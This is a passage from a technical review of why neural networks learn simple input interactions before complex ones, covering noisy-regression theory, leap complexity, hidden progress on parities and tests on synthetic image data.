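No published study appears to have tracked individual AND and OR interactions during a large language model's pretraining or during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own responses. Lou and colleagues' comparison includes models trained in both ways, but only after their training was finished.

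The fine-tuning results may not apply to pretraining or reinforcement learning. Much of pretraining uses text that the model has not seen before, so the late growth of interactions that fit only repeated examples could be weaker or absent. Reinforcement learning often has no single correct response whose probability researchers could track, so they would have to choose a fixed response and measure its probability at every checkpoint, even after the model had stopped producing it.

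## Explaining simple-before-complex learning by shrinking noise

In their 2024 paper on the two phases, Ren and colleagues also try to explain why simple interactions come before complex ones. Complex interactions are more sensitive to noise, so a noisy network fits its targets best by relying mainly on simple ones. If the noise shrinks during training, complex interactions gradually become worth using. They call this a mathematical proof of the two phases in the abstract, but in the slides for their conference talk they say more cautiously that it holds "under certain assumptions". The proof's value depends largely on how realistic those assumptions are.

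### Training as regression towards the finished network

The argument starts from the fact that AND effects add up exactly to a network's outputs on masked versions of an input. Give every set of variables T a trigger, J_T, which is 1 when all the variables in T are visible and 0 otherwise, and a weight, w_T, equal to its AND effect. The output with only the variables in S visible is then

v(S) = Σ w_T · J_T(S)

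where the sum runs over all sets T. The empty set's trigger is always 1, so its weight is a constant, equal to the output for a fully masked input. The derivation covers only AND effects, since OR effects are their mirror image.

Next, Ren and colleagues treat training as a regression, a search for the weights that best reproduce the outputs of the finished network, whose weights are w*. The regression minimizes the squared difference between v(S) and these outputs, averaged over all 2ⁿ masked inputs. Real training is very different because it changes parameters shared by all inputs and fits labels rather than a finished network's outputs. Ren and colleagues justify the simplification by noting that different networks trained for the same task usually have similar interactions, so there is roughly one set of interactions to learn.

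This regression alone cannot describe the course of training, because its best solution is w* from the start. Ren and colleagues therefore add random noise to the triggers. The noise on each trigger is independent, with mean 0 and variance 2^|T|s², so the variance doubles with each variable added to the set. They treat the best weights at a given noise level s² as the network's state at some point in training, and assume s² falls as training goes on.

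### A penalty that doubles with every variable

The noise in a trigger reaches the output multiplied by the trigger's weight. On average, it therefore adds the squared weight times the noise variance to the squared error. Writing y_S for the finished network's output, the quantity to minimize is

average over S of (y_S − Σ w_T · J_T(S))² + s² · Σ 2^|T| · w_T²

This is a form of ridge regression, a standard statistical method that penalizes the squares of the coefficients. Here a weight of 1 costs 2s² for a single variable, 4s² for a pair and 1,024s² for a set of ten. The solution is

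ŵ = (JᵀJ + 2ⁿ diag(c))⁻¹ JᵀJ w*

where J is a table of triggers with one row for each masked input and one column for each set, and diag(c) is a diagonal matrix of the noise variances.

Two variables are enough to see how it works. Suppose that in the finished network the constant is 0, each variable has an effect of 1, and the pair also has an effect of 1. The outputs are then 0 with nothing visible, 1 with either variable visible and 3 with both. Call the constant u, each single effect x and the pair's effect z. The formula becomes three equations:

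(4 + 4s²)u + 4x + z = 5
2u + (3 + 8s²)x + z = 4
u + 2x + (1 + 16s²)z = 3

| Noise level s² | Constant | Each single effect | Pair's effect | Single ÷ pair | Sum of the three effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 2.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.02 | 0.81 | 1.3 | 2.84 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

As the noise falls, every effect grows, but the pair's effect lags behind those of the single variables before catching up. At s² = 0.01, the single-variable effects slightly exceed their final values because they make up for part of what the pair doesn't yet contribute.

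For the general case, Ren and colleagues study the matrix, with one row for each set, that converts w* into ŵ. They prove that rows for sets of the same size have the same length (the square root of the sum of their squared entries). They also propose that smaller sets have longer rows than larger ones, and that the ratio between the lengths falls towards 1 as the noise falls. They support this proposal with numerical checks for several values of n, but do not prove it.

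The formula also limits how strongly noise can favour simple interactions. When s² is very large, the length of a row for k variables is proportional to √(5^(n−k) · 2^k)/2^k, so each added variable divides it by √10, or about 3.2. With ten variables there are 45 pairs and only 10 single variables, so a factor of 3.2 does not put order 1 ahead of order 2. If all the finished network's weights were random and equally variable, orders 1 and 2 together would make up only about half of the total strength at the highest noise. In the measured networks, they make up almost all of it at the end of the first phase. The penalty alone cannot produce such a strong preference, so the preference must also depend on which interactions the finished network has, or on the salience threshold.

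### Simple effects that come and go

A longer row does not guarantee a stronger effect, because each effect in ŵ also depends on the weights in w*. Suppose the finished network has only the pair's effect, so its output is 1 when both variables are visible and 0 otherwise.

| Noise level s² | Constant | Each single effect | Pair's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
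| 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At high noise, the single effects are stronger than the pair's, although the finished network has no single effects. They approximate the pair with a smaller penalty while the pair's own weight is heavily penalized, and they disappear once it is not. The theory therefore predicts that complex interactions will be delayed and that some simple interactions will grow and then fade.

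This resembles the "withdrawn" interactions that Jie Ren's group found, but those were between components of an intermediate layer, so they do not test this prediction directly. Comparing totals for each order, as the 2024 paper does, cannot test it either.

### Where the doubling comes from

Ren and colleagues derive the doubling from noise in the network's outputs. As calculated earlier, independent errors of variance s² in the masked outputs give the AND effect of T an error of variance 2^|T|s². They divide this error by the weight w_T to convert it into noise on the trigger, which should then have variance 2^|T|s²/w_T². But they note only that the variance is proportional to 2^|T|s², and then assume that it equals 2^|T|s² for every set.

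Dropping the weight from this expression creates the penalty. The penalty on a set is its squared weight times the variance of its trigger noise. If that variance is 2^|T|s²/w_T², the squared weights cancel and the penalty is 2^|T|s², whatever the weight. Changing the weights cannot reduce errors that are simply added to the outputs, so the best solution would be w* at every noise level and complex interactions would not lag. The theory instead requires noise that disturbs an interaction in proportion to its strength.

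Ren and colleagues assume "to simplify the proof" that the noise terms are independent, but this assumption doesn't fit noise in the outputs either. The effect of variable a and the effect of the pair a and b both depend on the output for a alone and on the output for the fully masked input, but with opposite signs. The errors in the two effects therefore have a correlation of −0.71.

It is also unclear what the noise corresponds to in a real network. Ren and colleagues point to the random parameters of an untrained network. They also cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large network contains a small part that could have learned the task by itself. But the initial parameters are drawn at random only once, before training, while averaging the loss over noise describes a network that is repeatedly disturbed by new noise. Training on small random batches of examples disturbs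 the parameters at every step, so it may be a better candidate, but the experiments do not measure this disturbance.

### Noise in the inputs

An earlier paper from the same group, *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), gives a better reason for noise to grow with an interaction's strength. It studies the effect of small random changes to the input variables themselves.

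In the simplest case, an interaction is proportional to the product of its variables' distances from their baseline values. Liu and colleagues set each baseline at the same distance, τ, from the variable's actual value. Noise ε in one variable then multiplies the interaction by 1 + ε/τ, and noise in k variables multiplies it by k such factors. If the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation σ and is independent across variables, the combined factor has an average of 1 and a variance of

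(1 + (σ/τ)²)^k − 1

Because the noise multiplies the interaction, a strong interaction fluctuates more than a weak one of the same order, as the 2024 theory requires. But the variance does not generally double with each variable:

| σ/τ | 1 variable | 2 variables | 5 variables | 10 variables | Ratio of 10 variables to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.105 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.05 | 8.31 | 33 |
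| 1 | 1 | 3 | 31 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

Under the 2024 assumption, the last ratio would be 512. The ratio gets close to that only if the noise is nearly as large as the change that masking makes. With small noise, the variance is roughly proportional to the order, so complex interactions are at a much smaller disadvantage. Real interactions can also contain higher powers of the variables, and Liu and colleagues extend the result to these only loosely, arguing that the coefficients of the different terms are "usually chaotic".

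The idea was tested on image classifiers and on networks for tabular data by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the inputs. The variance of the interaction effects increased roughly exponentially with order. This is weaker support than it seems, because irregular responses to the noise would produce exponential growth whatever the network had learned, just as measurement noise does. Complex interactions also changed more than simple ones relative to their average size. But these averages cover all sets of input variables of a given order, including the many with almost no effect, for which any change is relatively large. A comparison restricted to salient interactions would be fairer.

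Liu and colleagues use the noise as a rough stand-in for natural variation, such as changes in an object's shape or rotation. An interaction that depends on many parts of an image is more likely to differ from one picture of a dog to the next, so it is a less reliable clue to the category. In their networks, simple interactions had more consistent effects across inputs of the same category. They stress that this kind of complexity differs from difficulty for people. A person recognizes a large ball as easily as a small one, but a network may need an interaction among far more pixels to detect that the large ball is one colour throughout.

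However, variation in the data does not shrink during training. It could explain why a network learns complex interactions more slowly or less strongly, but not why the best mix of interactions would shift towards complex ones later. The 2024 theory explains that shift by assuming that the noise falls.

The best evidence on timing in the 2023 paper does not depend on the shrinking-noise explanation. Liu and colleagues compared the effects of each order at every epoch with the effects of the same order at the end of training. Their similarity score is the total strength shared by the two moments divided by the total strength present at either. For example, suppose one effect goes from 2 at some epoch to 3 at the end, and another goes from −1 to 1. Effects with opposite signs share nothing, so the two moments have 2 units in common out of 5, and the score is 0.4. Low orders generally became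 similar to their final state earlier than high orders did. Noisy measurements would also keep the score for high orders low until late in training, so the real gap in timing may be smaller than the one in the plots.

### Networks with uncertain weights

If noise holds back complex interactions, a permanently noisy network should have fewer of them. Ren, Deng and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (2023), using networks that learn a normal distribution for each weight instead of a single number. Such a network predicts by drawing several sets of weights from these distributions and averaging the resulting probabilities.

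Their argument has the same outline as the later theory. First, they replace the uncertain weights with noise in the inputs and early layers of an ordinary network, and tune the noise to give similar features. In four networks, the mismatch in the last layer, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 is a perfect match), was between 0.06 and 0.16, compared with 4.5 to 21.4 for a crude alternative that used the same normal distribution for every feature. They then apply the variance formula for noisy inputs, and finally treat learning as a regression on noisy triggers. In the solution, an interaction's strength is proportional to the mean of its trigger divided by the trigger's variance.

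The last step assumes that the triggers of different interactions vary independently, on the grounds that the interactions usually share few variables. This assumption is doubtful when the input has few variables. For example, two random sets of five variables out of ten share 2.5 variables on average, and noise in a shared variable affects both triggers.

A bigger problem is that this regression has only one target, the correct output for the complete input, so any interaction can substitute for any other as long as the sum is right. The result therefore favours simple interactions even if the task requires a complex one. The 2024 version improves on this by fitting the weights to match the finished network's output on every masked input, which determines what each interaction should be. The 2023 paper acknowledges that a Bayesian network can learn complex interactions when the task requires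 them, by reducing the uncertainty of its weights.

The experiments compared Bayesian and ordinary networks in three ways, on handwritten digits, small photographs and two tabular datasets:

| Ordinary network | Bayesian network |
|---|---|
| Uses the average weights of the trained Bayesian network | Trained as usual |
| Trained as usual | Made by adding uncertainty to the ordinary network's weights |
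| Trained separately | Trained separately to the same training accuracy |

High-order interactions were much weaker in the Bayesian network in all the comparisons. But in the middle comparison the Bayesian network was not trained, so the difference there cannot be due to what it learned. Averaging probabilities over ten random sets of weights probably smooths out irregularities in the outputs, and these irregularities contribute most to high-order effects. Averaging would shrink independent errors to about a third of their size. The same smoothing affects the separately trained pair, which otherwise comes closest to testing whether noise changes learning. Comparing the Bayesian network with an average of ten ordinary networks would help to separate the effect of averaging from any effect of noise on learning.

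### What the fitted curves show

To compare the 2024 theory with real training, Ren and colleagues took the salient interactions of each finished network as w*. At several epochs in the second phase, they chose the s² that best matched the predicted distribution over orders to the measured one. Their plots show a good match for image classifiers, BERT models and a network for three-dimensional scans.

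This is closer to fitting a curve than to predicting one. The finished network supplies the end point, so at s² = 0 the formula returns that end point whatever the network has learned. At earlier epochs, the measured curve determines s². The match could still have failed, because a single adjustable number has to reproduce the shares of ten orders. It is therefore some evidence that complex interactions lag roughly as a rising penalty implies. But a penalty that tripled with each variable, or one that grew in proportion to the order, might match just as well, and Ren and colleagues do not report trying either.

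They acknowledge that they do not know how s² depends on training progress, and say that it probably does not fall linearly over the epochs. The theory can therefore predict the order of the changes but not their timing. It is also unclear whether the best-fitting values of s² decreased on their own or were constrained to decrease by the fitting procedure. If they decreased on their own, that would support the central assumption.

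The theory explains much less about the first phase. Ren and colleagues describe this phase as the network moving from its random initial interactions to the best solution under large noise. However, the formula for that solution does not contain the initial interactions, so it cannot show how or how quickly they fade. It also does not explain why the network should reach that solution before the noise begins to fall. Since the formula assumes that noise is present throughout, the first phase is consistent with the theory but does not follow from it.

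The measured distributions are normalized, so they show only shares of the total strength, but the theory also predicts the total. In the first two-variable example, as s² falls from 1 to 0, the share from single effects falls from 82% to 67%, while the total rises from 0.65 to 3. Researchers could test this prediction by choosing s² from the shares alone and then checking whether it also gives the right total. They could do the same for individual interactions, including the simple ones that should appear and then vanish.

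The targets should also come from somewhere other than the network under study. One could take w* and the schedule for s² from one training run and use them to predict a second run that starts from different random parameters. A useful baseline would be to predict that the second run repeats the first, since the theory adds little unless it is more accurate than that.

The most demanding test would change the noise directly. Larger batches, for example, make the training steps less random. If parameter noise holds back complex interactions, larger batches should make them form earlier relative to simple ones, and adding random disturbances to the parameters should delay them. Because such changes also affect how fast a network learns, networks should be compared at the same training loss, not after the same number of epochs.

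## What gradient descent does on functions whose interactions are known

Theorists choose a formula, draw random inputs, compute each label from the formula, and work out from the gradient which parts of the formula a network learns first. This lets them compare the network's interactions with the true ones, which researchers cannot do for a network trained on photographs or film reviews because nobody has a formula for what it should learn.

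In the simplest setting, an input has d variables, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label depends on only a few of them, and the network has to learn which ones. The label can be written as a weighted sum of products such as x₁x₂x₃. These products are parities, so their weights are Walsh coefficients. They describe a function over random inputs, whereas the tracking studies measure responses to masked versions of one input.

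### How x₁ leads to x₂ and x₃

Compare two labels that contain the same three-way interaction:

staircase: y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃
parity: y = x₁x₂x₃

Take a single neuron that outputs σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d), where σ is a smooth nonlinear function, called the activation. Its weights start out random, with a typical size of 1/√d. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts them a little after each example or small batch to reduce the squared error. While the output is still close to zero, the average push on a weight is proportional to

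average of y · xᵢ · σ′(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d)

Suppose for simplicity that σ′(u) = 1 + u + u²/2 + … near zero. A product of variables averages to zero unless each one occurs an even number of times, so most terms vanish. The largest ones left are:

| Weight | Push from the staircase | Push from the parity |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | w₂w₃ |
| w₂ | w₁ | w₁w₃ |
| w₃ | w₁w₂ | w₁w₂ |

The push on w₃ has the same formula in both columns, but w₁ and w₂ change differently over time in each. In the staircase, the term x₁ pushes w₁ up from the start. A larger w₁ lets the term x₁x₂ push on w₂, and larger w₁ and w₂ together let x₁x₂x₃ push on w₃. If the weights start at zero, then after a short time t they are roughly t, t²/2 and t⁴/8. At t = 0.5 this gives 0.5, 0.125 and 0.008.

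With the parity, weights that start at zero never move. Weights that start at 1/√d have a gradient of only about 1/d in size, which is 0.0001 for 10,000 variables, compared with 1 for w₁ in the staircase. The gradient from a single example is noisy. Averaging over m examples reduces the noise to about 1/√m, so detecting a gradient of 1/d takes about d² examples, or 100 million for 10,000 variables. For a parity of k variables, the gradient is about d^(−(k−1)/2) and the number of examples needed is about d^(k−1). Learning the staircase takes a number of examples proportional to d, because the random errors in all d weights add up even when the gradient is large.

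### The merged-staircase property

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, worked out which functions a network can learn from a number of examples proportional to d. A function has the merged-staircase property if its non-zero terms can be ordered so that each term adds at most one variable that no earlier term contains. The staircase qualifies, but the parity does not, because its only term adds three variables at once. A term may combine variables from several earlier terms, so x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ also qualifies, although it has no interactions of order 2 or 3. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not qualify, because x₃x₄ adds two new variables at once.

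The theorems cover wide networks with one hidden layer, a smooth activation and squared loss. Training uses each example only once, and the number of relevant variables stays fixed while d grows. Under these conditions the property is necessary, because without it the error stays above some positive limit for any choice of learning rates or regularization.

The condition is only nearly sufficient. For example, swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves the label x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ unchanged. In the limit of large d, training therefore keeps each neuron's weights on x₁ and x₂ equal, so the network must give x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ the same coefficient, although only x₁x₃ is in the label. Abbe and colleagues prove that coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid such failures with probability 1.

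The proof of sufficiency uses an unusual network whose two layers train one after the other. Its activation is a polynomial of degree 2^(8P) for P relevant variables, which is about 17 million for three variables. For simple staircases like the one above, the proof needs much weaker assumptions, mainly that the activation's derivatives at zero are nonzero up to order P. This condition is useful because each further variable depends on a higher derivative, as the table of pushes shows.

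In a simulation with an ordinary activation, a network of 100 neurons was trained on 100 input variables with the label x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄. As expected, it learned the four terms one after another, from the one with the fewest variables to the one with the most. All four terms have a coefficient of 1, so differences in coefficient size cannot explain the order.

The property applies to parities, but an AND interaction behaves differently. The dog's snout, an AND of three patches, has a non-zero Walsh coefficient for every subset of those patches, including each single patch. It therefore has the merged-staircase property, and the initial gradient on each relevant weight does not shrink as d grows. An AND of ten variables also has this property, though its coefficients are far smaller. An interaction that would count as complex in the tracking studies can be much easier to find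 than a parity of the same order.

### From single steps to leaps

The 2022 theorems do not show how hard it is to learn a function that lacks the property. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) addresses this with a measure called leap complexity. When a function's non-zero terms are put in order, each term adds some number of new variables. The leap is the largest of these numbers, using the order that makes this maximum as small as possible. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the terms add one, two and four variables in the order written, and no other order has a smaller maximum, so the leap is 4.

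Their main conjecture is that SGD needs about d^(Leap−1) steps, or about d if the leap is 1. Each step uses one new example, so SGD needs the same number of examples. The table applies the formula to three labels that share a six-way interaction, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Label | Leap | Examples needed | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁵ | 10 billion |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
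| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d | 100 |

A kernel method, which fits weights to fixed features, would need at least about d⁶ examples for any of these labels. The simpler terms do not help it because it cannot build new features from them.

The conjecture is much broader than what the paper proves:

| Claim | Inputs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected networks with standard random starting weights need about d^(Leap−1) steps of ordinary SGD | ±1 or normally distributed | Conjecture, with rare exceptions |
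| A network with one hidden layer finds the relevant variables of nested products in about that many steps | Normally distributed | Theorem, for a modified form of SGD |
| Algorithms that receive only noisy averages of the label times some function of the input need about d^Leap such averages | ±1 | Theorem |

The modified SGD trains one layer at a time and repeatedly rescales or caps the weights. The last theorem does not apply directly to ordinary SGD, which works from individual examples. However, its d^Leap matches the conjectured total computing time, because each step involves d weights. The conjecture is therefore still unproven for ±1 inputs when the leap is above 1.

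A simulation with ordinary training supports it. The label was the sum of x₁ and three products, which multiplied the first 5, the first 9 and the first 14 of 100 variables. The network learned x₁ in roughly d steps, the five-way and nine-way products in about d³ steps each, and the 14-way product in about d⁴. The nine-way product took no longer than the five-way product because each adds four variables to those already learned. Between these gains, the loss stayed on long plateaus. Abbe and colleagues describe the path as moving from saddle to saddle, where a saddle is a point with almost no gradient even though lower losses are nearby.

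Leap complexity measures how hard it is to find the relevant variables, which is most of the difficulty when there are only a few. When there are many, combining them can be harder than finding them. For example, a label could include each of many variables as a separate term, plus the parity of half of them. Its leap is 1, but according to the 2023 paper, the parity may still be hard for a standard network to express. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) studies a related class, hierarchical staircase functions. These include merged staircases in which each term combines a limited number of earlier terms with at most one new variable, so a deep network could build them in stages.

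### Progress that the loss does not show

A lone parity is the extreme case, since it has no simpler terms for the network to learn first. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on parities of two to four variables out of 10, 20 or 30. They tried 15 combinations of architecture and width, with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. In every setting, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps for some learning rate. In most architectures, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped quickly.

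Several observations count against the explanation that such a curve comes from SGD searching at random until it finds the right variables. A random search would succeed most often at the very start, but none of a million runs finished much earlier than was typical. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and very little on which examples the network then saw. Widening the network, which would amount to running more random searches in parallel, stopped speeding up training beyond a certain width.

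Barak and colleagues found that the gradient distinguishes relevant from irrelevant variables from the start of training. For a parity of k variables among d inputs, the average gradient is about d^(−(k−1)/2) on a relevant weight and d times smaller, about d^(−(k+1)/2), on an irrelevant one. They call this difference a Fourier gap and prove it for a neuron whose starting weights are all 1. As SGD follows the gradient, the relevant weights slowly separate from the others. The largest change in any weight since the start of training therefore rises while the loss is flat, and it behaves differently when a network trains on pure noise.

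A simplified network makes the delay easy to calculate. It divides the inputs into three groups, with one relevant variable in each, and multiplies together a weighted sum from each group. On average, only the three relevant weights move. If they are all equal to w, each grows at a rate of w², the product of the other two, and the coefficient of the correct parity in the output is w³. With a starting value of 0.1:

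| Time | Each relevant weight | Coefficient of the correct parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |

The weights take more than half the time to double, and most of the coefficient's growth comes in the last ninth. If each group has 100 inputs that all start with a weight of 0.1, the output initially contains all 1,000,000 possible three-way products with the same coefficient, 0.001, so the correct one doesn't stand out. Barak and colleagues prove for networks of this type that, as d grows, the error stays at or above 49% for nearly all the time before the network reaches perfect accuracy.

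The epoch at which a tracking study first detects an interaction in the output is a late estimate of when the interaction began to form. With a salience threshold of 0.03, for example, the interaction in the table would first count as present at a time of about 6.8, three-quarters of the way through, although its weights had been growing steadily from the beginning. However, not every case involves a long hidden build-up. In wide networks whose activation was a polynomial of degree k, the error fell steadily from the start.

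### Reused examples and other losses

The leap results assume that training never repeats an example, but in practice it usually does. Abbe and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that repetition would lower the number of examples needed to about d^(Leap/2) at best. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues disproved this for normally distributed inputs in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024). For many functions, two steps on the same batch are enough to find relevant directions, and the number of examples needed is proportional to d whatever the leap.

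One example is the label y = z³ − 3z, where z is a normally distributed combination of the inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of y·z is 3 − 3 = 0, so the label is uncorrelated with z. (Its leap is 3, because the definition counts powers when inputs are normally distributed.) But the average of y³·z is 324. The first step on a batch adds a small multiple of each example to the weights, in proportion to its label. If an example is then reused, the neuron's input already depends on y, so the second gradient contains higher powers of y, which can be correlated with z. In simulations with 5,000 variables and 15,000 examples, the network found the direction of z in two steps when examples were repeated, but learned nothing when trained on new examples.

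Repeating examples does not remove every obstacle. If the label is an even function of z, so are all its powers, and none of them has a linear relationship with z. Dandi and colleagues prove that no fixed number of steps is enough to learn such a label. The ±1 parity has a similar problem, because higher powers of the label y add no information: y² is always 1 and y³ equals y. Barak and colleagues found that networks can still learn parities from fewer examples by repeating them, but the networks fitted the training examples long before they predicted new ones correctly.

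*On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) shows that the difficulty of finding the relevant variables also depends crucially on the loss function. With squared loss, the gradient contains the label only in its original form, and learning is as hard as for algorithms limited to correlations with the label. The gradient of the absolute error instead contains the sign of the error, which at the start of training is the sign of the label. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of sign(y)·z is about −0.44, so the first step already points along z.

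### Inputs that are uneven or related

Parities are also hard because the inputs are perfectly balanced. Suppose each variable is +1 with a probability of 60%, so that its mean is 0.2, and write it as 0.2 plus a deviation u. The parity becomes

x₁x₂x₃ = 0.008 + 0.04(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) + 0.2(u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃) + u₁u₂u₃

The formula is the same, but relative to these inputs it now has single-variable and pairwise parts, which make it a staircase. The push on each relevant weight is about 0.04, however many irrelevant variables there are. With balanced inputs and 1,000 variables, it would be about 0.001.

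*Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) proves a general version. If the inputs have small random biases, a network with one hidden layer can learn any function of a few ±1 variables from about d² examples. The paper concludes that hard cases are rare. Its result describes how the number of examples grows with d, and the constant factor can still be large. For a ten-variable parity with the same bias of 0.2, the single-variable coefficients are 0.2⁹, or about 0.0000005.

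Real inputs are also related to one another. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) studies inputs governed by a few hidden variables. When the label was the parity of three hidden variables, the number of examples that standard SGD needed barely changed with d once d was large. A rough calculation suggests why. If a third of the inputs copy each hidden variable, a neuron's total weight on that variable is the sum of d/3 random numbers of size 1/√d, which is typically about 0.58 in size for any d. The push on that total weight, a product of two such sums, is then about 0.33 instead of 1/d. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) concludes that SGD can efficiently learn functions of k variables when successive examples come from a random walk. Each example then differs only slightly from the one before, so a change in the label can point to a relevant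 variable.

Gradient descent learns the parts of some functions in a natural order, even when the inputs are independent and normally distributed. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) examines a label that is the sum of two ReLU neurons, each of which outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The direction midway between the two neurons' weights has a leap of 1, and the direction that separates them has a leap of 2. Training finds the midway direction first, then splits it into two.

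### What decides the order

These results show that networks don't always learn the largest interactions first, or the lowest-order ones first. When the label is 0.01x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ and there are 10,000 input variables, the three-way interaction is a hundred times larger than the effect of x₁. But the initial gradient on w₁ is about 0.01 from the small term and 0.0001 from the large one, so the network learns the effect of x₁ first. As w₁ grows, the gradients on w₂ and w₃ also grow.

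The size of the coefficients still matters, within limits. If the coefficient of x₁ were 0.00001, its term would push more weakly than the three-way term and would hardly help. A small term also helps less because its push on w₁ stops once the network's output matches it. Roughly, the leap determines how quickly the amount of training needed grows with the number of variables, and the coefficients determine the constant factor.

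Order can mislead as well. Consider the label

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇

The single-variable terms help the network find all four variables in the four-way interaction, but no other term helps it find x₅, x₆ or x₇, the variables in the three-way one. The leap theory therefore predicts that the network will learn the four-way interaction from about d examples and the three-way one only after about d². Networks usually learn simple interactions first because these are more likely to require finding few new variables, but they can learn a complex interaction sooner when other terms have already helped them find its variables.

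In the noisy-regression theory, an interaction's penalty depends only on its order, so the theory cannot explain why x₁x₂x₃ is much easier to learn in the staircase than by itself. One could test the two accounts on real data by removing the simple cues that share variables with a known complex interaction, for example by balancing the training examples so that no single word predicts the label. If simpler interactions help the network learn complex ones, the complex interaction should then form much later, even though its size and order have not changed.

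## Learning the pairwise patterns in data before the higher-order ones

Nobody can write down the formula behind a collection of photographs or stories, but researchers can make artificial copies of the data that keep only some of its patterns. If a network performs equally well on the real data and on a copy with only pairwise patterns, it is probably not yet using more complex patterns. Repeating the comparison during training shows roughly when that changes. For images, the method needs no masking or baseline value, because the network always receives complete inputs.

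In a simple example, each image has two pixels, each either 1 or −1. The pixels are always equal in class A and always opposite in class B. Each pixel averages 0 in both classes, so a copy of the data that keeps only the averages is the same for A and B, and a network can only guess the class. The covariance of the pixels (the average product of their deviations from their means) is 1 in A and −1 in B, so a copy that also keeps the covariance still separates the classes.

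These are dependencies in the data, but a network may need interactions in its function to use them. Quirke and Belrose (2025) prove in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* that if all classes have the same average products of up to N variables, no polynomial of degree N can predict the class better than a constant guess, for the usual convex losses. In the example, the product of the two pixels predicts the class better than a constant guess but no weighted sum of them does, so a network that tells A from B must contain an interaction.

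### Image classifiers

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained networks on synthetic copies of CIFAR-10 and tested them on the real photographs. For the simplest of the three main copies, they drew the images in each of the ten classes from a single normal distribution. They made the other two with generative networks. The table shows for how many training steps a ResNet-18 trained on each copy matched the accuracy of one trained on the real photographs.

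| Training images | Patterns kept | Steps with equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distributions | Means and covariances of each class | About 50 |
| WGAN, a generative network | Some higher-order patterns as well | About 1,000 |
| cifar5m, from a diffusion model | More higher-order patterns | About 2,000 |

Four other architectures, including a vision transformer, also learned from increasingly realistic copies in this sequence. So did a ResNet-18 pretrained on another image collection, which makes it unlikely that the pattern comes only from random starting weights.

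Only the first copy has an exact limit on order. Cumulants are the parts of higher-order statistics that lower-order ones do not account for. A probability distribution's non-zero cumulants can stop at order 2, as they do for the normal distribution, but not at any higher order. The last two rows therefore rank the copies by realism. Equal accuracy is also a loose criterion, since two networks can be equally accurate but make different mistakes.

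Refinetti and colleagues also worked out the sequence mathematically for a single neuron that separates two classes of points. Its weights first line up with the difference between the class means, then adjust for the covariances, and finally move closer to the best solution under the influence of fourth-order statistics. But the neuron computes a weighted sum throughout, so its boundary between the classes stays a straight line and its sum never contains an interaction. Higher-order statistics can therefore change what a network learns about single variables, and a network's growing sensitivity to them does not prove that it is learning complex interactions.

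Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. This tests more directly what an ordinary network responds to. In one test, they edited images of one class to have the means and covariances of another. After 1,024 steps, ConvNeXt networks assigned over 40% of these images to the second class, compared with 10% by chance. The effect is strong, but the networks still assigned more than half of the images to other classes.

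Another test used images that matched the low-order statistics of their class but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked earlier, and at a lower level, on images that matched only first-order statistics than on those that also matched second-order ones. It later declined, often to below chance, so the trained networks no longer relied on the early cues in the same way. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, however, no network beat chance using first-order statistics. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the colours, fonts and backgrounds vary too much for average pixel values to distinguish the digits, which would leave the networks no informative first-order statistics to learn first.

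### Word pairs in language models

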